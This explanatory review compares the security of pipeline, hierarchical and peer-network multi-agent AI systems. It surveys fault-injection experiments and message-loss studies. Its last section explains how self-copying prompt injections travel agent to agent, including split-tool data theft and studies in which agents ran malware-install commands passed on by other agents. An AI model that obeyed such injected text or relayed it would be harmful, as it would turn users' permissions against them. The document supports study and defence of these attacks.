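# Pipelines, hierarchies and peer networks of AI agents: the security weakness of each

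## Agents, the three topologies and trust boundaries

An AI agent is a large language model (LLM) that can use tools to take actions such as reading files, browsing the web or running code. The model receives a task, chooses an action, reads the result and chooses again until it treats the task as finished. Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025) defines agents as "LLMs autonomously using tools in a loop". A multi-agent system consists of several agents that pass work to one another. Its topology is the graph of which agents can send messages to which others. Topology matters for security because it helps determine how far an attacker's influence or an agent's mistakes can spread.

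### Why builders split the work

One reason to use several agents is that each has its own context window, the limited amount of text a language model can take in at a time. In the research tool that Anthropic describes, a lead agent sends others to search in parallel, and each returns a condensed result. This arrangement outperformed a single agent by 90.2% on the company's internal test. Anthropic attributes the advantage mainly to the fact that several agents can use more tokens (the units of text that a model processes) on a problem than one can. Its multi-agent systems use about fifteen times as many tokens as an ordinary chat.

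Builders also split work because it makes the software easier to manage. *Magentic-One* (Fourney, Bansal and colleagues, 2024) describes a system in which a developer can add or remove an agent without changing the others. The coordinating model picks from a handful of agents, and the chosen agent picks from its own short list of actions, so no single model has to choose among dozens of actions. As a side effect, the agents have different tools, so the agent that browses the web is not the one that runs programs.

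Splitting a task among several agents does not always improve performance. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, compared 260 configurations on six benchmarks while holding tools, prompts and computing budget constant. Multi-agent results ranged from 80.8% better than a single agent's on financial reasoning, which divides easily into parts, to 70.0% worse on planning tasks in which each step depends on the last. Part of their explanation is that agents must compress what they know into messages, which loses information.

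### Pipeline, hierarchy and peer network

A multi-agent system can be drawn as a directed graph. Each agent is a node, and an arrow from agent A to agent B means that A can send messages to B. B can send messages to A only if there is also an arrow from B to A. *Multi-Agent Systems Execute Arbitrary Malicious Code* (Triedman, Jha and Shmatikov, 2025) formally defines a multi-agent system this way, as a set of agents and a set of connections between them.

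In a pipeline, agents run in a fixed order and each works on the output of the one before. Studies also call this arrangement a chain, or describe it as linear or sequential. The pipeline in *MetaGPT* (Hong, Zhuge and colleagues, 2023) is modelled on a software company and has five language-model agents, each with a different prompt. A product manager turns the user's request into a requirements document, an architect turns that into a design, and a project manager turns the design into a list of tasks. An engineer then writes the code and a quality engineer tests it.

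In a hierarchy, a higher agent assigns work to lower ones and collects their results. The agent at the top is the orchestrator, which splits the task and chooses which agent acts next. An agent that receives its task from an orchestrator is a sub-agent. The graph is a star if there is one level of sub-agents and a tree if there are several.

Magentic-One, from Microsoft Research, uses a star topology. Its orchestrator directs a web browser agent, a file reader, a coder and a computer terminal. The terminal contains no language model and runs the code or commands it receives. Before each step, the orchestrator answers five set questions, including whether the task is complete, whether the team is repeating itself, which agent should act next and what instruction to give it. It answers them from its notes and the conversation so far, so sub-agents' reports influence its next choice, which an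 attacker can exploit.

In a peer network, agents message one another directly and no agent is in charge. Studies also call such networks flat or mesh, though here "mesh" means a network that links every pair of agents. Du, Li and colleagues built a small mesh in *Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate* (2023). They put a question to several copies of a model, showed each copy the others' answers, and asked it to revise its own. With three agents and two rounds, accuracy on an arithmetic test was 81.8%, compared with 67.0% for a single agent. The researchers also found the agents relatively "agreeable", and prompts that made them more stubborn led to longer debates and better answers. A dishonest peer could exploit this readiness to adopt other agents' answers.

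Real systems mix these shapes. MetaGPT's agents work in pipeline order, but they post their documents to a shared pool that any agent can read, so the paths open to information are closer to a mesh. The engineer, for example, can fetch the original requirements without going through the architect. *Improving the Efficiency of Language Agent Teams with Adaptive Task Graphs* (2026), which uses MetaGPT's original release as a baseline, describes the last stage as a loop in which the quality engineer writes a test, runs the code and debugs it, for up to five rounds. Anthropic's research tool is a star during the search, followed by a pipeline stage in which one further agent receives everything and adds citations. In other systems, the links between agents change while the task runs. Baek, Abuadbba and colleagues (2026), in *Connecting the Dots in Agentic AI Security*, treat these dynamic topologies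 as a separate class and warn that they complicate authorisation and monitoring.

### Four agents, wired three ways

For example, a user wants a chart of prices from a public website, and four agents handle the request. A web reader fetches and summarises pages, a planner decides what to do, a coder writes programs, and an executor runs them.

In the pipeline, the agents run in the order reader, planner, coder, executor. Each agent passes text only to the next, so text from the reader takes three steps to reach the executor. Because no link runs backwards, the executor cannot report a program crash to the coder.

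In the star topology, the central planner exchanges messages with each of the other three agents, which makes six directed links. The reader and the coder have no direct link to the executor, so the reader's text and the coder's program each reach it in two steps, through the planner.

In a full mesh, each of the four agents can write to the other three, which makes twelve directed links. The reader can therefore write directly to the executor.

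| Wiring | Directed links, four agents | Directed links, *n* agents | Steps from reader to executor | Agents whose loss cuts the others off from one another |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pipeline | 3 | *n* − 1 | 3 | planner, coder |
| Star around the planner | 6 | 2(*n* − 1) | 2 | planner |
| Full mesh | 12 | *n*(*n* − 1) | 1 | none |

The difference in the number of links grows as agents are added. Ten agents need 9 links in a pipeline, 18 in a star and 90 in a mesh, so putting a check on every link takes far more work in a mesh.

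The last column covers agent failures. In the pipeline, if either the planner or the coder fails, nothing from the reader reaches the executor. In the star, if the planner fails, the other three agents cannot communicate. If the coder fails, the system loses a skill, but the remaining agents stay in contact. In the mesh, if any one agent fails, the other three can still reach one another.

Extra connections can help a system withstand a breakdown, but they also give hostile text more ways to spread. If the reader agent picks up such a text in the pipeline, both the planner and the coder process it before anything reaches the executor. In the star, only the planner does, and in the mesh, the text can go straight to the executor. A compromised executor can't send messages to any other agent in the pipeline, but it can reach all of them in the star and the mesh. The number of steps is not a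 measure of safety, because an agent in between may drop the hostile part, copy it word for word, or restate it as its own conclusion. Only experiments can show which of these happens.

### Trust boundaries and the confused deputy

A trust boundary is a point where data or requests pass between parts of a system that deserve different levels of trust, so it needs a check. In the four-agent example, one boundary lies between the open web and the reader, because anyone can publish a page. Another lies in front of the executor, because running a program can do damage that reading a page cannot. Baek and colleagues distinguish an agent's boundaries with humans, other agents, tools and services, and the surrounding environment. A single attack may cross several of them.

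Web browsers use fixed rules to keep one site's content away from another's. Triedman and colleagues observe that in multi-agent systems the line between trusted and untrusted content is blurry. This is because of how language models take input. Conventional software can store instructions and data separately, but Mostafavi (2026) notes in *Trustworthy Agentic AI* that in an agent system natural language serves as input data, program logic and message format all at once.

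In indirect prompt injection, an attacker exploits this by planting instructions in content that an agent reads while working for someone else, rather than writing to the agent through its own input channel, as in direct prompt injection. In the example, the page of prices might contain an instruction addressed to any model that reads it. If the reader includes that instruction in its summary, the planner receives it from a fellow agent instead of a stranger's website. The planner can then judge it only by its wording, unless the message carries its provenance, a record of where a piece of data came from that is kept as the data moves between agents.

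A related problem arose in computer security long before language models. In *The Confused Deputy*, Hardy (1988) tells a nearly true story about a compiler, a program that translates source code, at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. The compiler had permission to write files in its own system directory because it kept usage statistics there. The same directory also held the company's billing records. Users could name a file to receive debugging output, and one user named the billing file. The operating system allowed the write because the compiler had permission, and the billing information was lost.

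The compiler was a confused deputy, a program tricked into using its legitimate authority for someone who lacks that authority. It had permission to overwrite the billing records, and the user did not. Hardy's diagnosis is that the compiler had two sources of authority, its own permission and that of the user who started it, and no way to state which one it was using. A first repair let the compiler switch between the two, but some applications soon needed more than two. Hardy favoured capabilities, tokens that each identify a particular file and grant permission to use it. The user would give the compiler a capability for the output file, and a user without access to the billing records would have no capability for them.

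The four agents can reproduce this failure. The executor has permission to run programs on the user's machine and whoever wrote the web page does not, but a planner that acts on the page's text lets that person use the executor's permission. Triedman and colleagues describe how sub-agents in such a case pass on an outsider's request so that it looks like the trusted output of a trusted agent. Broad permissions make the failure worse. Wibowo and Polyzos (2025) point out in *Toward a Safe Internet of Agents* that many agents act with their user's full credentials, so an agent meant to edit a few files can also delete others. Capabilities would narrow those permissions, but an agent would still have to work out from prose what its user wants, a difficulty that Hardy's compiler did not have.

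### What a diagram of links leaves out

A diagram of links shows which agents can message which others, but not whose messages count as instructions or which tools and data each agent has.

*CAMEL* (Li, Hammoud and colleagues, 2023) introduced a system, also called CAMEL, of two agents that send messages to each other. One agent plays the user and gives instructions, while the other plays the assistant and carries them out under a prompt that forbids it to instruct its partner. Baek and colleagues class CAMEL with the peer systems, which fits its links, but its authority is that of a small hierarchy. An attacker who controls the instructing agent can give orders, while one who controls the assistant has to work through the content of its answers.

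A sub-agent has no authority over its orchestrator, but the content of its messages can still change what the orchestrator does next, for example when it reports that a step has failed. Such a report affects the control flow, the order in which agents and tools are called. Triedman and colleagues class status reports and error messages as metadata, which coordinates agents, and separate it from the data that agents produce. They also note that in every topology they examined, each agent can see part of the history of what the others did, so text can reach an agent by routes that the diagram doesn't show.

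A builder can move tools between agents without changing how the agents are connected. If the reader agent in the four-agent example gets the executor's power to run code, a hostile page needs to mislead only that agent, however the four are connected. Wibowo and Polyzos therefore find both a strength and a weakness in pipelines. A compromised stage can use only the tools connected to it, but the next agent treats its output as trusted context. In a hierarchy, the orchestrator decides at run time which agents a request reaches, so access depends on its judgement rather than on fixed wiring. In a peer network, a compromised agent can address any peer directly.

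### Threat models

A threat model states who misbehaves and what that party controls. Research on multi-agent systems uses at least five:

- A malicious user gives the system a harmful task, such as writing a program to damage someone else's computer. Every agent works as its builder intended.
- Malicious outside content reaches a system whose user and agents are honest. The attacker controls only a web page, a file or an email. Triedman and colleagues work under this assumption.
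- A compromised agent sends whatever the attacker wants. The most general version is a Byzantine agent, which may behave in any way at all, including telling different peers different things.
- An honest but faulty agent makes mistakes that nobody planned, for instance a coder that introduces a bug. *On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents* (2024) studies faulty agents, with MetaGPT among its systems.
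- A damaged message arrives incomplete or altered although sender and receiver both work properly. Hong and colleagues compare the gradual version to the game of telephone, and have their agents exchange structured documents to limit it.

A defence against one of these threats can be useless against another. Provenance helps against malicious outside content because it lets the planner distinguish a web page's request from the user's. It doesn't help against a malicious user, whose request does come from the person the system is meant to serve, so the system has to recognise the harm and refuse. Refusal gives little protection when an honest user asks for a summary of a malicious page, because the request itself is harmless.

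A second agent that checks the work, or a vote among several, can remove errors that occur independently. But an attacker who controls an agent can choose errors that the checker is likely to miss, or behave well until an important step. Kim and colleagues found that systems which merely combined the outputs of isolated agents amplified errors by a factor of 17.2, compared with 4.4 under a central coordinator. They attribute the difference to the coordinator catching errors before they reach the final output. This is evidence that a hierarchy helps when models make mistakes on their own, but the experiment included no attackers, so it provides little evidence about how a coordinator would handle a web page written to mislead it.

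Studies usually measure attacks by the attack success rate, the share of attempts that reach the attacker's goal as the study defines it. The goal may be a harmful answer in one study and a program running on the victim's computer in another, so equal percentages may not mean equal danger. Baek and colleagues list such differences in measurement among the obstacles to comparing studies. They also examined 22 attack studies in detail, all with public code or data, and found that these mostly tested single agents. There is therefore much less evidence about topologies than the volume of work on agent security might suggest.

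## Faulty agents and lost messages in pipelines and hierarchies

Two experiments tested how pipelines and hierarchies cope with failures not caused by an outside attacker. In the first, one agent made mistakes. In the second, every agent did its job, but messages between agents were lost or damaged. Pipelines did badly in both. Hierarchies did best in the first but as badly as pipelines in the second, mostly because the two experiments connected the agents in their hierarchies differently.

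### One faulty agent

In the first experiment, reported in *On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents*, Huang and colleagues made one agent faulty in each of six existing systems without telling the other agents. One of their two methods, AutoTransform, uses a language model to rewrite the agent's profile, the standing instructions that define its role. The model works out the agent's task from the profile, lists errors that other agents would be unlikely to notice, and writes a new profile that keeps the agent's normal duties but adds those errors.

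AutoInject edits an agent's messages before they reach other agents, without changing the agent itself. Researchers can set the share of messages that contain errors and the share of lines that are wrong in each of those messages. By default, every message from the faulty agent has errors in a fifth of its lines. Rewriting an agent's profile gives much less control. GPT-3.5 agents told to put syntax errors in 20% of their lines did so in 1.6% on average, and when the target was 40%, the actual share ranged from 0% to 90%.

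The six systems fall into three groups. The pipelines are MetaGPT, where the faulty agent is the engineer, and Self-collaboration, where an analyst, a coder and a tester work in turn. The "flat" systems are CAMEL and SPP, in which a single model plays two to five characters who work on a program together. The hierarchies are MAD, where two agents debate and a third judges, and AgentVerse, where a group of four includes a planner, a solver and a critic. The tasks were writing short programs, solving arithmetic puzzles with hidden traps, translating ambiguous sentences and judging which of two chatbot answers was better. Each task had a score out of 100.

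| Structure and model | No fault | AutoTransform | AutoInject |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pipeline, GPT-3.5 | 55.6 | 38.2 | 38.3 |
| Pipeline, GPT-4o | 67.2 | 30.1 | 44.1 |
| Flat, GPT-3.5 | 54.4 | 43.9 | 40.3 |
| Flat, GPT-4o | 67.5 | 56.9 | 60.5 |
| Hierarchy, GPT-3.5 | 53.0 | 46.6 | 48.1 |
| Hierarchy, GPT-4o | 67.8 | 60.8 | 64.0 |

Without faults, the three structures scored within three points of one another. A faulty agent lowered scores by an average of 23.7 points in the pipelines, 10.5 in the flat systems and 5.5 in the hierarchies. (The paper's abstract gives these drops as percentages, but they are points on the 100-point scale.) Scores fell most in program writing, by an average of 22.6 points, and least in translation, by 4.7.

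Both models are old, so the sizes of these drops are a poor guide to current systems. Under AutoTransform, the pipelines lost 37 points with GPT-4o, the better model, and 17 with GPT-3.5, because GPT-4o was better at following the instruction to make errors that others would miss. Jia, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *MAS-FIRE*, introduced 15 kinds of fault into three multi-agent systems. They also found that more advanced models, though better at reasoning, were more vulnerable to corrupted prompts because they followed them more strictly. According to a summary by Meiklejohn (2026), in *Getting Up to Speed on Multi-Agent Systems, Part 4*, GPT-5 had a robustness score of 6.3% when its prompt told it to trust another agent unconditionally, while the older DeepSeek-V3 scored 70.6%.

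The finding that pipelines are weak has been more consistent across tests than the exact numbers. Jia and colleagues report that designs with feedback loops neutralised more than 40% of the faults that made linear workflows collapse. Huang and colleagues repeated their test with LLaMA-3.1-70B, an open model. Under AutoTransform, hierarchies lost 9 points, flat systems 38 and pipelines 62. Under AutoInject, hierarchies again lost least, but flat systems lost slightly more than pipelines, so the order of those two is less certain.

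### What the hierarchies had that the pipelines lacked

Huang and colleagues attribute the hierarchies' resilience to a higher-level agent that always sees several versions of the answer. In MAD, the judge reads two debaters' answers to the same question, so it can compare a faulty debater's answer with the other's. The tester at the end of a pipeline sees only one program and has to find the mistake without another version to compare it with.

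Scores for individual systems support this explanation and also suggest that the label "hierarchy" is too broad. In program writing with GPT-3.5, AutoInject lowered MAD's score by 8.5 points. It lowered the score of AgentVerse, the other hierarchy, by 23.2 points, the same as for the MetaGPT pipeline. So most of the hierarchies' advantage on this task came from MAD, the system with rival answers. AgentVerse did outperform MetaGPT when the errors were more extensive. With three fifths of the lines wrong in every message from the faulty agent, MetaGPT scored 6.7, AgentVerse 37.8 and MAD 47.4.

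The experiment also compared whole systems, which differ in their prompts, tools and number of agents (two to five) as well as their structure. Self-collaboration and SPP only write programs, the task that errors damage most, and neither is a hierarchy. CAMEL counts as flat, although one of its two agents gives the other orders. Tools made a large difference to the two pipelines. Self-collaboration runs its code through an external compiler, so syntax errors lowered its score by less than one point, while MetaGPT's fell by 21. Errors that left the code runnable but wrong lowered Self-collaboration's score by 35 points, because a compiler can't detect them.

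A smaller test came closer to isolating the effect of structure. The team gave the arithmetic puzzles to two groups of four agents, one a star with a leader and three workers, the other a mesh. The star's score fell from 36% to 30% under AutoTransform and to 28% under AutoInject. The mesh's fell from 28% to 20% and 16%. With only 50 questions in the puzzle set, these drops amount to three and four correct answers for the star and four and six for the mesh, a difference too small to settle which structure holds up better.

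In the main experiment, the faulty agent was usually one that did the work, such as a coder or a solver. Faults in agents that assign work did more harm. In program writing, CAMEL scored 29.3 with a faulty assistant and 25.3 with a faulty instructing agent, and MetaGPT scored 26.8 with a faulty engineer and 22.0 with a faulty product manager. The difference was largest in AgentVerse, which scored 16 on the arithmetic puzzles when AutoTransform had rewritten its solver. Adding a faulty critic lowered the score to 14, while adding a faulty planner instead lowered it to 2.

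*From Spark to Fire* (2026) reports a similar pattern in two systems with star topologies. An error planted in the central agent spread further than one planted in a worker. In a system built with LangGraph, a framework for connecting agents, an error at the centre led to failure throughout the system every time. A hierarchy can therefore contain a worker's mistakes only while the agent above the worker is working correctly.

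### Adding a challenger or an inspector

Huang and colleagues tested two remedies on programming tasks, using the multi-agent systems Self-collaboration and CAMEL. The first, the Challenger, adds to every agent's profile the ability to question the messages it receives. Without this addition, many agents just carry out their own step, even when they know enough to notice that an earlier one went wrong. The second, the Inspector, is an extra agent that intercepts all messages and corrects any errors it finds.

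| Self-collaboration, program writing | No fault | AutoTransform | AutoInject |
|---|---|---|---|
| No remedy | 76.2 | 43.3 | 40.9 |
| Challenger | 74.6 | 70.7 | 72.0 |
| Inspector | 76.4 | 74.4 | 67.7 |
| Both | 76.8 | 75.0 | 73.8 |

Together the two remedies recovered 96% of the points lost to AutoTransform and 93% of those lost to AutoInject. They made almost no difference when there were no faults. This suggests that pipelines do poorly partly because their stages accept whatever they receive, which a builder can change without altering how the agents are connected.

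The Inspector is a single point of failure because it reads and can rewrite every message, and the experiment assumed that it was honest and working. Both remedies also rely on a language model's judgement. The same study found that a code comment claiming that a bug had already been fixed could lead agents in all six systems to accept the faulty code. A model checking another agent's work also reads that agent's account of it, including code comments, which a compiler would ignore.

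### Messages that never arrive

The second experiment left the agents alone and damaged their messages. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Messages Go Wrong*, carried out more than 29,000 runs on 100 tasks, which included administering a website, shopping online, fixing bugs in real software projects and doing office work. They used three recent models, DeepSeek V4 Flash, Qwen3.8-27B and Qwen3.5-9B. Their software intercepted a message after one agent had written it and before the next could read it. They distinguish four boundaries where this can happen:

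- I1 is the first dispatch of the task to the agents. The team left it undisturbed, because losing it can stop the work from starting at all.
- I2 carries requests for action, such as an instruction to look something up.
- I3 carries observations, the results that a tool or website returns.
- I4 is the evidence handoff, where a worker passes its findings to an agent that checks them or decides.

The team built three workflows in AutoGen, a framework for multi-agent systems. The sequential workflow is a pipeline in which a planner, a worker, a verifier and a decision agent act in that order. In the hierarchical workflow, a supervisor gives the task to a worker, receives the worker's evidence, checks it and decides. The "flat" workflow adds one link to the sequential pipeline, so the worker's evidence reaches the decision agent directly as well as through the verifier. Despite its name, it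 is still a pipeline rather than a peer network.

The main comparison used six faults. One was the loss of a request at I2, and the other five affected the evidence handoff, where a message could go missing, miss its deadline, arrive with parts removed, arrive with altered content or be replaced by an outdated message. Under these faults, the flat workflow completed 53.0% of its tasks, the pipeline 3.3% and the hierarchy 3.2%. Even on tasks that each had completed without faults, the pipeline and the hierarchy failed in about 97% of cases when faults were introduced.

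Changing the model made little difference, because no model can use evidence that never reaches it. Among runs matched across all models and workflows, changing the model turned between 0.2% and 4.5% of failures into successes, while switching to the flat workflow did so for 19.3% to 27.0%.

### Failures that nobody notices

A lost message tends to be noticeable because the next agent is left waiting for it. Zhou and colleagues call a failure silent when the system continues after the fault with no immediate sign of trouble, then fails the task. Of the 8,335 failures for which they had complete records, 20.7% were silent, and the rate varied greatly with the type of fault.

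| Fault | Silent share of failures |
|---|---|
| Message arrives with parts missing | 76.2% |
| Message arrives with altered content | 26.3% |
| Outdated message arrives | 10.0% |
| Request lost (I2) | 2.3% |
| Evidence lost or past its deadline (I4) | 0% |

Partial messages are hard to notice because the remaining text still reads as a proper message. In one run on a copy of the Reddit forum, a worker's message reached the verifier without three required pieces of evidence. The verifier accepted it, and the workflow ran to the end. The final answer was correct, but the run counted as a failure because the task also required the supporting evidence. The study therefore counts some answers as failures because they lack proper support, which is a stricter standard than many benchmarks use.

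The harm from a partial message depends on the task. In the flat workflow, partial messages caused every software repair task to fail, while altered content caused only 3.1% to fail. In online shopping, altered messages did more harm, with a failure rate of 99.6% compared with 53.0% for partial ones. The researchers explain that the software tasks require explicit evidence for the final decision, which a partial message may lack. In shopping, an agent may already have done what the user wanted before the fault spoils the record of it.

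In the first experiment, obvious errors sometimes did less harm than subtle ones. Huang and colleagues put errors into one message in five and raised the share of wrong lines in those messages from 40% to 60%. Three of the six systems then wrote better programs, because the other agents noticed the errors and asked for corrections. A fault is more dangerous when the next agent sees no reason to question it, so an attacker who wants to stay hidden has reason to use small omissions.

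A second route does little against silent failures. Zhou and colleagues found that the flat workflow cut the overall failure rate from about 95% to 32% in runs with complete records, but silent failures fell only from 17.6% of runs to 16.6%. About half of the flat workflow's remaining failures were therefore silent, and monitoring that checks only for missing messages and timeouts would miss them.

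### Why the bypass helps only at the evidence handoff

The flat workflow's advantage depends almost entirely on where the fault occurs. When a message was lost at the evidence handoff, the flat workflow's success rate was 66.5 percentage points higher than the pipeline's and 66.6 points higher than the hierarchy's. When the content at that handoff was altered, its advantage was about 42 points. For faults at I2 or I3, the three workflows' success rates were within 0.7 points of one another.

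This is because the bypass starts at the worker. If the planner's request never reaches the worker, the worker has no evidence to send by either route. If a website's reply to the worker is lost, it is missing from both routes. Once the worker has gathered the evidence, however, a fault on the way to the verifier does not affect the copy sent directly to the decision agent.

The 53.0% figure also reflects the researchers' choice of faults, because five of the six occur at the one boundary where the bypass helps. If most of them had affected requests or observations instead, the results for the three workflows would have been much closer. The result is good evidence that a spare route protects what is sent along it, but it doesn't show that flat workflows withstand faults better in general.

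An agent can also recover lost information if it gets another chance to look for it. In the website administration tasks, agents query the site repeatedly. Zhou and colleagues examined 110 runs of the pipeline and hierarchy with the DeepSeek model in which an observation was lost. In 82 of them, the worker later received another data table from the site, and 74 of these runs succeeded. All 28 runs without a later table failed. No agent called a tool after the evidence handoff, so information lost there could not be recovered.

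The two experiments disagree about hierarchies because they connect their agents differently. In MAD, the agent at the top receives answers to the same question from two agents, which gives it some redundancy. The AutoGen hierarchy has none, because its supervisor receives one worker's evidence over one link. If that evidence goes missing, the supervisor has nothing to compare or fall back on, like the last agent in a pipeline.

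The type of fault differs too. A faulty debater still sends an answer that the judge can compare with the other one, whereas a lost message leaves the recipient nothing to compare. Neither experiment tested message loss with a supervisor that gives several workers the same task. Such a supervisor should be able to lose one worker's report and still use the others, but the workers would be duplicating each other's work.

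### The arithmetic of single paths

Long single paths often fail even when each handoff is fairly reliable, because every handoff has to work. Suppose a task needs four handoffs in a row, each works 95% of the time, and failures are independent. The whole chain then works with probability 0.95⁴, or about 81%, so nearly one task in five fails.

If the system has two such paths and they fail independently, both fail about 3.4% of the time (0.185 × 0.185). If one good delivery is enough, the system therefore works about 97% of the time.

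Real systems often share some of the path, as the flat workflow does. If the first *s* of the four handoffs are common to both routes and each handoff works with probability *p*, the system works with probability *p*<sup>*s*</sup> × (1 − (1 − *p*<sup>4−*s*</sup>)<sup>2</sup>). With *p* at 95%, this gives:

| Handoffs common to both routes | Chance that the task gets through |
|---|---|
| 0 (fully separate paths) | 97% |
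| 1 | 93% |
| 2 | 89% |
| 3 | 86% |
| 4 (a single path) | 81% |

Duplicating only the last handoff recovers less than a third of what full duplication would. To get the full benefit, a builder has to separate the routes from the start, which requires a second worker with its own source and uses more tokens.

The 95% figure is an assumption, but one estimate of a similar quantity is close to it. Rong He (2026), in *Decomposition Buys Integrity, Not Yield*, analysed 1,012 recorded runs of multi-agent systems and estimated that a brief from one agent to another leads to work that fits the request 93.9% of the time. At that rate, four handoffs in a row succeed 78% of the time, and at least one of two independent four-handoff paths succeeds 95% of the time. The estimate rests largely on one framework in which the number of handoffs varied enough to measure their effect. It may also be too low,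 because runs that go wrong tend to repeat themselves and so record more handoffs.

The calculation for two paths also assumes that the receiver can tell a good delivery from a bad one. This is easy when one message is missing, but when two messages contradict each other, the receiver can tell that something is wrong but not which message is correct. This may be why the flat workflow gained less when messages were altered than when they were lost. A third independent copy would allow a majority vote, as long as dishonest agents cannot coordinate their votes.

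### Faults common to both paths

The most important assumption is that agents make errors independently. If two agents read the same wrong web page, the second path carries the same error and does not raise the chance of success. Yu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *From Local Errors to System Failures*, compared shared errors with errors confined to one agent in six kinds of workflow, including a pipeline, a hierarchy, a mesh and a voting group. They gave the agents questions that require facts from several documents, and planted the same error either in the agents' shared input or in only one agent's input.

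An error in one agent's input lowered accuracy by about 2 to 4 percentage points on average, depending on the model, while the same error in every agent's input lowered it by 16 to 27 points. With the shared error, accuracy in a mesh built on Qwen2.5-14B fell from 38% to 8%, even though every agent could consult every other. The comparison isn't perfectly even, because the shared error also puts more wrong text into the system. But agents that all start from the same false information have little basis for correcting one another. Using the same model for every agent may create a similar problem, because copies of a model are likely to make the same mistakes.

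Resending a message has the same limit, because another copy of corrupted evidence repeats the error. Fetching the evidence again from its source can replace the corrupted version. Zhou and colleagues tested both kinds of protection on 106 failures. Resending lost requests and discarding duplicates rescued 67.9% of them. Checking the evidence and fetching it again if it looked incomplete or inconsistent rescued the other 32.1%. Neither method rescued any of the other's cases, so a system needs both.

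They then combined the two protections and widened the fault step by step, with 18 runs for each condition. When only the first evidence handoff was corrupted, the pipeline succeeded in all 18 runs with protection and in none without it. When the fault also corrupted the freshly fetched evidence, the protected pipeline failed every time, while the flat workflow still succeeded through its direct link. When the fault reached that link too, the flat workflow failed in all 18 runs.

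Random faults rarely affect every route at once, but an attacker who knows how the agents are connected can cause this by targeting a source or agent that all routes depend on. Such an attacker can also write text that each agent in a pipeline passes on intact. In either case, multiplying the reliabilities of the separate handoffs no longer gives a useful estimate of the risk.

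## An injected instruction that copies itself down a pipeline

An attacker who plants an instruction in a web page, file or email usually reaches only the first agent in a pipeline, the one that reads outside material. The agents with more powerful tools often come later. In *Prompt Infection* (2024), Lee and Tiwari describe how an attacker can reach those agents by adding a request that every agent repeat the instruction in its own output. They compare the attack to a computer virus because each agent that obeys produces a new copy for the next.

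### Why an ordinary injection often stops early

Most agents rewrite what they read. In the earlier example of a reader, a planner, a coder and an executor, suppose the page of prices contains a planted instruction to run a program. If the reader tries to obey, nothing happens, because it can't run programs. If it does its normal job instead, it summarises the prices and leaves the instruction out. Either way, the instruction never reaches the executor.

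*Kill-Chain Canaries* (Wang, 2026) tracked injections through this process in 950 runs on five frontier models, recording whether each was stored, relayed and executed. Anthropic's Claude dropped the injected text at the summarising stage.

A request for repetition is meant to get the text past that stage. If it works, the attack on the four agents goes like this:

1. The reader opens the page, takes the planted text for an instruction and includes it in its summary.
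2. The planner receives the text as the reader's work, follows it and repeats it. It may add information that the reader did not have.
3. The coder finds the part that concerns programming and writes the program.
4. The executor runs the program with the user's permissions.

An injected instruction can do damage even when no single agent has all the tools the attack requires. In the data theft that Lee and Tiwari describe, one agent can read private data and another can run code. The injected text contains a task for each agent, and the stolen data travels with the text from one to the other. Giving agents different tools is therefore weak protection if the same text can reach all of them.

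### The 2024 experiments

Lee and Tiwari tested GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 Turbo, both now well out of date. They compared instructions that copied themselves with instructions that did not, for goals that included data theft, scams and misinformation. In one arrangement every agent could see the whole conversation, and in the other each agent saw only what the previous agent sent. Copying matters most in the second arrangement, because a later agent sees the instruction only if the one before repeats it.

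The self-copying version generally succeeded more often, and it still spread when agents did not share all their messages. Being the better model did not make GPT-4o safer, because once compromised it carried out the attacker's instructions more competently. It was similarly better at making hidden errors in the experiment by Huang and colleagues.

The two researchers also tested a defence they call LLM Tagging, which labels each agent's output as coming from an agent, not the user. The label did little on its own but greatly reduced the spread when they combined it with existing defences against prompt injection.

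One likely reason is that the label records only the last sender. After the first stage of a pipeline, every message comes from an agent, so an accurate summary and a copied instruction carry the same label. Full provenance would also record that a sentence in the coder's input came from a stranger's web page. This history is hard to preserve when each agent rewrites the text, because a sentence in the planner's output may draw on both the user's request and the page.

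### Each stage treats the last one's output as its assignment

An agent in the middle of a pipeline gets all its work from the agent before it. MetaGPT's engineer, for example, builds whatever is on the task list. The pipeline would stop working if such agents were as suspicious of their input as they should be of a web page. Anything the first stage reads can therefore influence how the last stage uses its authority, even if the last stage never handles outside material itself.

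Lupinacci, Pironti and colleagues (2025), in *The Dark Side of LLMs*, tested this inherited trust by giving 18 models a command that would install malicious software. Seventeen models carried it out when it came directly in the prompt, 15 when it came from a document the agent had retrieved, and all 18 when another agent passed it on.

The perfect score overstates the effect, because most of the models were already vulnerable by the other routes. The evidence that a fellow agent's request is more persuasive comes only from the one model that had resisted the direct command and the three that had resisted the document. Those few did comply when a fellow agent gave them the same command.

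A more recent experiment suggests that agents are much more likely to pass on a self-copying text when they receive it as instructions than when they receive it as ordinary material. In *Mind Viruses* (Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues, 2026), each agent had a file that its software loaded into the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before anything else. Agents that had saved the text in this file passed it on successfully in 55% of attempts. Agents that had saved it in another file succeeded in only 17%, mostly because they never mentioned it to the next agent. In a pipeline, the previous agent's output arrives as the task itself, which is closer to receiving it in the system prompt.

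### How far copies travel with newer models

Papadopoulos and colleagues also measured how well such texts survive a long series of agents. In their "virus chain", two agents exchange messages, and the software wipes their conversation history. An agent that has saved the text in its files then meets a new partner. The researchers used a language model to write many variants of each text and kept the ones that spread best.

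Rewording was again an obstacle. Some texts promoted an ideology, and agents often changed the message over as many as ten handoffs while still passing it on. One text about American technological dominance came to be about the kind of computer the agents were running on. The variants that kept their content tended to include an instruction to copy them word for word, a solution Lee and Tiwari had used two years before.

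Other texts told agents to take actions, from saving an advertisement in a file to deleting a user's files. Their success rate dipped at the second handoff and then stayed roughly constant. An attempt to create a text that stole secrets was less successful, failing completely on Claude Haiku 4.5 but having some success on Gemini 3 Flash.

A constant rate at each handoff still means that few copies get far along a single path. If an instruction survives each handoff 55% of the time, it reaches the fourth agent in a pipeline about 17% of the time (0.55³). The multiplication that made long pipelines unreliable in the previous section works against the attacker here. At 95% per handoff, however, the instruction would arrive 86% of the time, so an attacker gains a lot from text that agents copy faithfully. (In a peer network, where one agent can pass copies to many others, the arithmetic is different.)

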